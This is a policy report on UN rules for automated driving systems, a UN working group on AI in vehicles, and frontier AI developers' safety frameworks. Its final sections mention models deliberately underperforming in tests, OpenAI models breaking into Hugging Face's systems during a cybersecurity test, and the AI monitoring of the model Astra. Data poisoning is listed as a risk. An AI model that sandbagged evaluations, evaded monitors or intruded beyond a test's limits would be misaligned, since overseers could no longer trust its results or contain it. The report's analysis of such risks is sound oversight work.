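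Waymo's comparison with human drivers may need more work. Its crash statistics compare its cars with human drivers in general, so they don't directly show that the cars match a careful driver. NIEON, Waymo's imaginary driver, is much closer to the UN standard of a competent and careful driver. Under a proposal for the guidance, manufacturers would explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and no approach would be preferred in advance (GlobalAutoRegs). Waymo could therefore propose NIEON, and a competitor could propose something else.

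The rules also require things that a voluntary framework can leave out. The company has to apply its method to the system it wants approved and show the results to an authority. It has to argue both that the system is safe and that it meets each requirement, and the Alliance complains that the GTR mixes these two tasks. The Alliance also objects to the prescribed structure of claims, arguments and evidence, because many companies organise their work differently and would have to rewrite it. This is a real burden, but a common structure makes it easier for an authority to compare companies' reasoning and spot what is missing.

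Baidu's nine items would serve as headings for a safety case, and Baidu would have to supply evidence under each one. An OASISS report could support a claim about scenario coverage, but the rules do not require that method. Siddartha Khastgir, who presented OASISS to GRVA, welcomed the rules as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

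Wayve's position is more awkward because it supplies driving software for other companies' cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and its approval authority, the VCA, suggested in October 2026 that a driving system could be approved as a separate technical unit, as tyres and lights already are. A supplier could then have its system assessed once instead of for every car model. They acknowledged that the requirements would be hard to split, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The rain example illustrates the first problem, because the software supplier knows the detection range but the stopping distance depends on the car's tyres and brakes.

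### Why the drafters set so few pass marks

Automated driving systems are so complex that the manufacturer's own documentation is needed to supplement performance requirements and tests, according to a recital in the European Union's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The UN drafters went further in the same direction. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, says the rules recognise "novel safety challenges" that require new regulatory tools.

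A pass-or-fail test works well for a seat belt, because a laboratory can reproduce the forces in a crash. For a single claim about rain, the company needed 48 combinations and still missed lorry spray. If the UN had fixed 48 official tests, nobody would have had a duty to look for other problems. Fixed tests also fit some systems badly. A city robotaxi needs to pass a test with children playing in a side street, but a lorry that drives itself only on motorways doesn't.

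A safety case requires the manufacturer to look for the dangers of its own system and makes it responsible if it misses an obvious one. This seems the right choice for a technology that changes so quickly. However, the manufacturer knows far more than the examiner and writes the document the examiner reads. The confirmatory tests and incident reports exist partly to correct this weakness, so a country that skips the tests loses a good deal of protection.

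The texts still contain some numbers. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters removed the square brackets around a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in a table on how the car should behave. Such numbers make sense for simple physical quantities but would be much harder to justify for something like "social behaviour", which is on Baidu's list.

### Vague thresholds

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes the most detailed case against the approach. It says the text defines no baseline for the competent and careful driver and no way to prove that a system is equally good. Manufacturers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the text doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, so the Alliance fears "an infinite test space".

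It can cite the US regulator NHTSA, which wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving did not yet exist. US law makes the problem worse because it requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can certify their own cars.

However, the Alliance proposes dropping the human comparison for now and relying on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. The comparison with a careful driver at least lets an investigator ask a concrete question, such as how fast that driver would have gone past a school. More usefully, the Alliance also suggests that regulators and researchers develop performance measures and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. Regulators could then replace vague terms with numbers one at a time, wherever the evidence is good enough.

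The European Commission and the United Kingdom have begun to do some of this. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Commission paper from October 2026 that proposes objective, measurable criteria for reportable occurrences, including thresholds for delta-V, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. Such a threshold could capture a serious crash, such as one in which the car's speed drops by 30 km/h, even if no one sees a doctor.

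The Commission also presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before anyone gets hurt. The researchers used driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well two indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving: the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the time until a collision if nobody changes speed. The distance measure scored 0.883 and the time measure 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is a good score, but most alarms would probably still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. An authority could use such an indicator to decide what to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing an approval.

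### Who is competent to judge a safety case

The Alliance claims that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR envisages. It adds that the draft doesn't clearly specify auditors' qualifications or how often they must audit, sets no deadline for decisions, and provides no appeals procedure. The Alliance has an interest in lighter assessment, and its claim about every jurisdiction is probably too strong, but the general worry is justified. Participants at a WP.29 workshop discussed allowing virtual tests in other UN rules, partly on the model of Regulation No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the qualifications of authorities and technical services were still among the open questions.

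In the rain example, an official who knew little about simulation might have been impressed by 14,400 clean runs and never asked about spray.

Authorities can hire technical services, and the testing industry is also involved in discussions of how to apply the rules. A new series of UN workshops on this began in October 2026, with co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the two co-secretaries come from OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies. Both organisations know the subject well, but they represent businesses with a stake in how demanding and expensive assessments become. The workshops will be more useful if governments also bring their own specialists and some real, anonymised safety cases.

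### When countries disagree

Under the 1958 Agreement, one authority's approval can let a manufacturer sell in many countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether authorities receiving another country's approval would also have to meet the Regulation's competence requirements. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would (GlobalAutoRegs). That is reasonable, because a small country shouldn't need a team of simulation experts to accept a foreign approval. But the receiving country may then be unable to tell whether the approval was any good, and manufacturers have a reason to apply to the least demanding authority.

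Under the GTR, by contrast, countries don't have to recognise each other's decisions, so a company may go through several audits of the same safety management system. AAMVA would like countries to recognise capabilities that a system has demonstrated elsewhere. The Commission's October paper proposes harmonised audits and mutual recognition of the resulting certificates. Harmonised audits should come first, because mutual recognition would require countries to accept certificates based on even the weakest audit.

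Countries will also need to share what they learn after deployment. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the road-safety group ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving. Suppose the same car model hits one cyclist in the rain in each of four countries. Each country's authority might think its crash was an isolated accident unless it could see the other three reports. AAMVA proposes an international database of incidents for this reason.

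Manufacturers also fear that plaintiffs will use their safety documents against them in American courts. The Alliance argues that the rules create a large body of evidence about a company's inner workings, and asks for protection for internal safety analyses. A safety case works best when engineers write down their doubts, and they will write down fewer if each one may be used in a lawsuit. Complete secrecy would be worse, though, because outsiders could never check whether the authority had done its job. AAMVA wants companies to publish summaries without confidential business information, and the Alliance accepts redacted public versions "where appropriate", so a compromise looks possible.

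### The guidance document and the second phase

The main short-term response to these objections is the Guidance and Interpretation Document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets out the text of the rules in a table beside explanations and examples. An example of an acceptable argument about rain could help two authorities reach similar decisions. But the guidance adds no obligations, so it can't supply a missing threshold. If it allows several ways of defining a careful driver, authorities will still have to choose between them.

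In May 2026 some governments wanted the guidance document early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). A version dated 13 November went to WP.29's session that month as an informal document, and WP.29 may adopt an official version in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 could therefore take effect some weeks before its official guidance exists.

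The drafting group starts the second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with a programme that runs to 2029. It plans at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Part of the work is to correct faults in the rules. A British paper from October lists undefined terms, wrong cross-references, missing units in the reporting templates, and a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence". Another paper identifies requirements with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. If no provision explains how to assess a requirement, one authority may examine it closely and another may skip it.

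Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want to fill a larger gap by clarifying how a car hands control back to a person. They warn that the current text could seem to require the system to start handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready to drive. Under their proposals, the car would check that the person can take the controls, reduce its own control gradually and take over again if necessary.

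The Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Unlike human drivers, thousands of automated cars can develop the same fault overnight because of a bad software update. The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between the manufacturer and the company that operates the service, and to explicitly link incident findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. That link would strengthen the final step in the rain example.

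Japan has proposed a discussion of end-to-end systems like Wayve's. It accepts that they can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but worries that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Under the proposal, the group would first identify the problems, then consider special requirements, and then draft amendments (GlobalAutoRegs). So end-to-end systems will probably be considered for approval under the general rules before any special requirements exist.

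The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). That description is fair, given the number of repairs already listed.

### The legal position in December 2026

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, because the objection period that began with the United Nations notice runs until 30 January 2027. Unless it is blocked, the Regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption. Twelve of the 58 parties would have to object to block it, which looks unlikely because at least four-fifths of those voting in June had to support the text.

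Until then, no authority can grant an approval under the Regulation, so a company that advertises its car as "UN-approved" for automated driving under No. 185 would be wrong. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the Regulation to its own approval system quickly, and Japan and South Korea to follow. Older rules also need to change, since many were written for vehicles with someone behind a steering wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France reported in March 2026 on 93 proposed amendments to existing regulations, most of them to accommodate automated vehicles.

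GTR No. 26 binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law, and the United States has so far moved more clearly towards voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments over a one-year period on new guidance that may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs).

An American manufacturer may therefore need a safety case to sell a car in Europe while its own government only recommends one. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA require safety documents through an ordinary regulation and audit them, without having to approve each system before sale. This would fit self-certification better than copying the European procedure. It would also leave the public more exposed to an unsafe system in its first months on sale, so NHTSA would need fast incident reports and a willingness to order recalls.

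### China's more detailed standard

China has moved faster towards binding law, issuing a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems in August 2026, two months after the UN vote. In January, its delegate had told GRVA that China planned for its national rules to add "more detailed provisions" to the draft GTR to fit its regulatory system (GlobalAutoRegs).

More detail would answer some of the Alliance's complaints. If a standard specifies the rain, the speed and the position of the pedestrian, the manufacturer knows what it has to achieve, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict. Less experienced inspectors can also run such a test. But the regulator has to choose the right cases in advance and keep them up to date. In the rain example, the car would have passed a test with sprinklers but no lorry.

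A company that sells in both China and Europe can probably use much of the same evidence in both places, because the rules have a common origin, but it needs a separate approval in each. China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, so it doesn't have to accept a European approval under Regulation No. 185, and European authorities don't have to accept a Chinese one. The company will probably have to prepare a broad safety argument for Europe and show that it meets China's detailed provisions.

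China's experience could also influence the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China and the United Kingdom are the two "ambassadors" who carry questions and findings from the new implementation workshops to the drafting group. If some of China's detailed provisions catch dangerous systems that a safety case missed, its delegates will be well placed to propose adding those provisions to the GTR.

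## The UN working group on AI in vehicles: from company practice to common guidance

Approval authorities already receive vehicles in which a neural network performs safety-critical tasks, but they have no agreed way to examine how the manufacturer developed it. In November 2024 the United Kingdom told WP.29 that several existing regulations require a functional safety assessment of vehicle systems, but that UNECE has no framework for assessing AI within those systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024). The listed regulations cover brakes, steering, emergency braking and driver assistance, so the gap affects ordinary cars as well as robotaxis.

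An auditor can't check a trained network, such as Wayve's, by reading its code. WP.29 set up an informal working group on AI in 2025 to address this problem. The group's planned output has since been scaled back from best-practice guidance to a non-binding "reference document", due in June 2027.

### From a discussion paper to a working group

The WP.29 secretariat raised the subject in a paper in June 2018. WP.29 welcomed the paper and referred it to a task force on testing automated vehicles. GRVA soon took over the task force, and the paper went to one of the subgroups, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018).

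GRVA began working on its own text in December 2020, and by November 2023 it had a draft resolution with principles and definitions. The draft then lost status at almost every step. GRVA renamed it a "guidance document" in January 2024 because of its limited maturity, and in March Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse even that. WP.29 adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). OICA had argued for the stronger status throughout, perhaps because carmakers prefer one mild global text to several national ones.

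The *Considerations* recommend that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. They don't explain how an authority should judge the validation.

The United States at first declined to support a new group without a specific list of objectives, and warned that a full UN framework would be premature. In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed four tasks: review the literature, write guidance on best practice, report to WP.29, and consider further work. The United States then agreed. The EU also supported the group, but insisted that its results should not prejudge whether countries need binding rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). WP.29 adopted the terms of reference in June 2025. The co-chairs come from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States.

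One year was too short, and in March 2026 WP.29 revised the terms. It replaced "best practice" with "current and emerging practices" and made the guidance a reference document with guiding questions and answers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026). The European Commission doubted that the new terms would still serve the countries that needed help, and asked whether the group just needed more time. Sweden accepted them but pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI, which was roughly the problem the group was set up to solve.

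### The draft and its catalogue of risks

The April 2026 draft defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", GlobalAutoRegs reports. Connectionist systems are networks of simple connected units, which in practice means neural networks. The definition rightly excludes hand-written rules, but it also seems to exclude decision trees learned from data, which can raise some of the same problems. OICA and CLEPA proposed defining AI as a field of computer science concerned with tasks that require human intelligence. That definition is much broader, and an auditor would find it hard to apply to a particular component.

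The draft lists four uses of AI in driving: perception, planning, motion control, and end-to-end systems such as Wayve's. It also covers uses outside driving, such as checking whether the driver is alert.

A catalogue from the same month lists 23 risks across five stages of an AI system's life. For each one, it cites relevant standards and other texts, including ISO/PAS 8800, the EU AI Act and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The risks in this table come from the catalogue and the May draft, and the examples are invented.

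| Stage | One of the risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Improper definition of the intended use | A company designs a network for motorways and then sells it for city streets |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour | The car brakes for a shadow, and nobody can find out why |
| Data | Data poisoning | Someone slips wrongly labelled pictures into the training set |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | No test includes a stop sign in fog |
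| Use on the road | Limited failure detection | The camera is dirty, and the network keeps reporting a clear road |

OICA and CLEPA submitted a list of 14 risks. The United Kingdom wanted a longer list, with six organisational risks that apply at every stage. These included a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and the people who verify it, and the gradual weakening of safety processes. The version that went to WP.29 in June 2026 largely follows the British view. It has seven risks for the whole life of a system, including inadequate governance and "process drift", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. This is an improvement, because a company can have an excellent test method and still release a bad network if the developers verify their own work.

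### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific of the standards behind the catalogue. Two older standards already cover much of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise without a malfunction, a field known as SOTIF. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, finds that these two standards do not fully address properties of AI such as robustness and transparency.

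ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a method for turning a vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on a network, and a life cycle for datasets. It also covers the period after sale, including retraining. It has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, while ISO 21448 does not.

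ISO says that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for ISO/PAS 8800 to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each company instead builds an assurance argument for its own project, much like the safety case in the UN driving rules. Two companies could therefore both follow the specification and set very different targets.

In June 2026 ISO began a technical report on applying the specification to automotive use cases, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). At the group's London session that month, ISO and the British standards body BSI presented a future ISO 8800, dated 2029, as a common framework for connecting the many general AI standards with the car industry's needs.

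### Three risks in one stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example of how an auditor could use this material. It applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs in camera images. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's planned path, the network must detect it correctly in 95% of frames, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. These thresholds are specific to the example, and ISO does not prescribe them.

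Distribution shift means that the conditions in use differ from those in the training data. In the example, the training images come from Germany, but the car is meant for British roads. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the company to analyse its datasets for weaknesses that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and to specify countermeasures. The company in the example removes the German signs that Britain doesn't use. This is sensible, but it doesn't add the British signs missing from the German images, and most of the remaining signs presumably stand on the right-hand side of the road. The company also starts with a network from a self-driving truck, whose camera may well have been higher than the car's.

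An auditor could ask for the detection results on British roads and a comparison of the cameras, including their height. A data check such as OASISS would help find the mismatch, and the road results would show whether it matters.

Insufficient test coverage is harder to fix. The specification requires a pass-or-fail criterion for every test, and enough tests to verify the safety requirements across the conditions the system is built for. Hawkins varies six of these conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three, so there are

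4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. With 43 types of sign that makes 74,304 cases, and the example has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, and the company fills gaps with synthetic images, but "complete" coverage clearly can't mean a photograph of everything. The testers therefore add combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. People who did not develop the network assemble this test set.

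The auditor could ask how many images cover each combination, how many of them are synthetic, and how the network did on the worst ones. In the example, the network meets its target up to a haze setting of 0.5. The stated aim is to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, so the auditor also needs to know how many metres of visibility a setting of 0.5 represents and how well people drive with that visibility.

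A network can meet the 95% requirement and still miss some signs completely. A car doing 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames a second. If the misses are spread evenly, the network misses each sign in eight or nine frames, which is harmless. But a network that sees 19 signs in every frame and never sees the twentieth also scores 95%. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of signs missed altogether. Hawkins derives the target from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but the frame-by-frame wording leaves that number out.

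Concept drift occurs when the correct output for the same input changes. In September 2023, for example, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lighting from 30 to 20 mph. A network that had learned to treat such streets as 30 mph roads would have been wrong overnight, even though its camera images had not changed.

No test before the sale can catch this. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting data from cars in use, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving the system. An auditor could ask who at the company watches for changes in traffic law, what triggers retraining, and how long the last few corrections took. The company should also show that it repeated its old tests on the retrained network, because a network can lose an old skill while learning a new one. This is called "catastrophic forgetting", and Canada asked the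 group to include it in the risk descriptions (GlobalAutoRegs).

### A Chinese-led project to set a number

In September 2026 China launched an international project to turn general principles of automotive AI safety into measurable targets. Chinese and American experts jointly lead the project, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries take part (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). The project is separate from the mandatory national standard that China issued in August. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, cites a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 hours of operation as a key measure for autonomous driving.

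Whether this limit is strict depends on what counts as an "incident". At an average of 30 km/h, 10,000 hours correspond to 300,000 km, so the limit allows about 5.4 incidents per million miles. Waymo's cars have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for its human benchmark. If the incidents were injury crashes, the limit would allow a car that drives worse than people. The limit makes much more sense if an incident can be milder, such as a fault that forces the car to stop at the roadside.

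Li says engineers then have to divide the overall figure among the AI subsystems and the scenarios they face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missed stop signs are allowed to make up one-twentieth of the total, or one failure in 200,000 hours, and that the car passes 20 stop signs an hour. The car can then miss no more than one sign in 4 million. By the same formula as for robotaxi deaths, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 12 million signs without a miss. Demonstrating the target for the whole car takes only 30,000 hours without an incident, which 100 robotaxis working 15 hours a day could complete in 20 days.

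A map could catch many of the signs that the camera misses, so the camera's own target could be looser. But the company would then have to show that the map and the camera rarely miss the same sign. An auditor would therefore have plenty of reasoning to check even with a numerical target, but the target would give authorities a limit that the company didn't choose, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not.

### How far the document may go

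Members of the UN group disagree about whether their document should recommend anything. In January 2026, Canada praised the group's work but urged experts to engage with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Canada has still sent the group detailed comments on risks and testing, so its caution seems to be about binding rules.

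Germany and Japan went furthest in the other direction. Shortly before the London session of 3 and 4 June, they proposed adding "recommended requirements" on datasets, test criteria, thresholds and continuous evaluation over the life of a vehicle. The American carmakers' association AAPC wanted factual statements in neutral language that would not pre-empt regulation. It argued that the response to AI should depend on the system, and gave predictive window defogging as one example. That is a fair point, since an AI system that defogs windows needs less scrutiny than one that steers.

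OICA and CLEPA wanted the table of risk-management practices to refer only to standards and their titles, and questioned the need for longer descriptions of the risks. France opposed some of the industry's edits and supported keeping two risks: unreliable estimates of uncertainty, and inputs that someone manipulates to fool the network. Citing only the standards would keep the table shorter and current for longer, but it would do little to show an official who has never audited a neural network what to look for.

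On 4 June, the second day of the session, the United States submitted red-line comments. It marked parts of the draft as outside the group's terms of reference and put other sections in brackets until it had consulted at home. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, by the end of the revisions, the group had limited the uses in the main text to driving functions and removed section 6 and a section on "other use cases". The timing suggests that the American comments contributed to the cuts, but the session report does not give the reasons.

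A reorganised draft from August restores some of the lost material, placing driver assessment and vehicle monitoring in an annex of examples. It also moves the table of practices for each risk to an annex, as the group had discussed in July, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The main text is to discuss recurring themes in the standards instead. This may read better, but an auditor will probably find the annex more useful.

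Industry plays a large part in the rewriting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, AAPC leads on the introduction, which defines the document's purpose and scope, and OICA and CLEPA lead on the uses and benefits of AI. China is among the leads on risk management. Anyone who wants a substantive change must submit a change request, which the whole group considers in session. Governments that read the associations' wording closely can therefore object to it.

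### The Dutch "AI management system"

At the October 2026 session in Tokyo, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through an "AI management system", which would require manufacturers to have processes for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as an addition to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates.

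The idea has precedents in UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156, which already require authorities to audit how manufacturers manage cybersecurity and software updates. The Dutch delegate had called them useful precedents in November 2024, before the AI group existed. The proposal also responds to a practical problem. If a company retrains its network every few weeks, an authority can't repeat a full approval each time, and waiting for one could delay a safety improvement.

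But the proposal goes too far in avoiding both AI tests for particular products and the re-approval of model updates. Auditors checking the stop-sign company's processes could easily overlook that its latest network misses one sign in twenty. Under the stricter *Considerations* of 2024, a significant change to a certified function should lead back to certification. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on a set of tests in advance. The company could release an update that passes them all, but would have to go back to the authority if the update fails one or extends what the system does.

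The Netherlands would also have to explain how the new system differs from the safety management system that UN Regulation No. 185 already requires for automated driving. The new system could add more for features that the regulation doesn't cover, such as an emergency brake that uses a neural network.

### The timetable and the document's force

In June 2026, WP.29 extended the group's mandate by one year so that it could submit a formal document for the June 2027 session. Working documents are due 12 weeks before the session, which probably means the end of March. The group scheduled two meetings after Tokyo, one online in November and one in Washington from 26 to 28 January, so it has little time left to settle its disagreements.

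The form of publication is still open, but the drafting instructions limit what the document can do. Drafters are supposed to avoid prescriptive guidance and use conceptual, "agreement-neutral" language that fits both the 1958 and the 1998 Agreement. Even if WP.29 adopts the text, no manufacturer will have to follow it, and an authority won't be able to refuse an approval merely because a company ignored it. It will probably carry less weight than the guidance on Regulation No. 185, which interprets particular paragraphs of a binding rule.

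An authority could still use the document to prepare an audit under a regulation that already requires a safety assessment. Suppose a carmaker seeks approval for an emergency brake that uses a neural network. The authority could take distribution shift from the document's list of risks and ask how the network performs in the countries where the car will be sold. If the carmaker has no answer, the authority could refuse approval because the carmaker has not shown that the brake meets the braking regulation.

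Creating a duty specific to AI would require amending a regulation. For automated driving, the group that drafted the UN driving rules is responsible for such amendments.

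## Frontier AI developers' frameworks and the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier AI frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting the severe risks of those models. No UN body approves general-purpose AI models the way vehicle authorities approve cars. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research group METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where several speakers wanted common ways to check developers' claims. The opening of the safety session consisted of general statements, and nobody presented a developer's framework to the delegates.

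### What a frontier framework contains

Frontier frameworks address harm on a much larger scale than a car crash. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks such as existential threats. If a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, neither document applies, and the company has to handle it under its other policies.

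OpenAI tracks a risk closely if it meets five criteria: a model could plausibly cause the harm, the ability involved can be measured, and the harm would be severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Requiring measurement keeps the list manageable, but a danger that nobody can measure yet may be just as serious. OpenAI lists some of these dangers separately for further research, including a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

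For each risk, the company sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protection. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the scarce experts needed to make new ones, being in a position to sabotage important work, and automating research. None of the four concerns cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity might not cross any threshold in Anthropic's table.

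Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in April the framework added lower "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

Even when two companies track the same risk, their thresholds can be far apart. One of Anthropic's triggers for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. One of OpenAI's triggers for its Critical level is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Using Anthropic's example, a fivefold rate sustained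 for a year would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Both companies have alternative triggers, but a regulator who read only that neither company had crossed its threshold would learn very little.

Anthropic admits that its threshold has also "proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 the company clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold by keeping progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed.

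The table compares how Anthropic and OpenAI get from evidence to a decision.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | A report on capabilities before release, and a report on safeguards for models that reach a threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
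| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Outside checks | A full review if a highly capable model's public report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review; a check on procedures about once a year | Outside tests if OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible |

OpenAI runs its tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. Automated tests come first, and the advisory group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model.

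All this is of little use if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals. Developers often describe their protection on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, with higher levels meant to stop stronger attackers. Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks, called 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2. Anthropic recommends something close to level 4 for any developer whose model could replace scarce weapons experts, but in the plan for its own models it promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones.

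### Who can change the policy

That gap between recommendation and plan is deliberate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

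Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it leads all its competitors, or if they all have strong protections and Anthropic does not. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to. The two columns may be the most useful part of the document for lawmakers, because they show what a leading developer thinks safety requires and how much of that it won't do voluntarily.

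The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued five versions in 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). The company publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions, so outsiders can see what has changed, but they have no say in the changes.

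Anthropic has sometimes reported its own lapses. In a review from October 2024, still included in Anthropic (2026), the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a weak test can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattacks

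OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows its framework in use. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

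In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its research computers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

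OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

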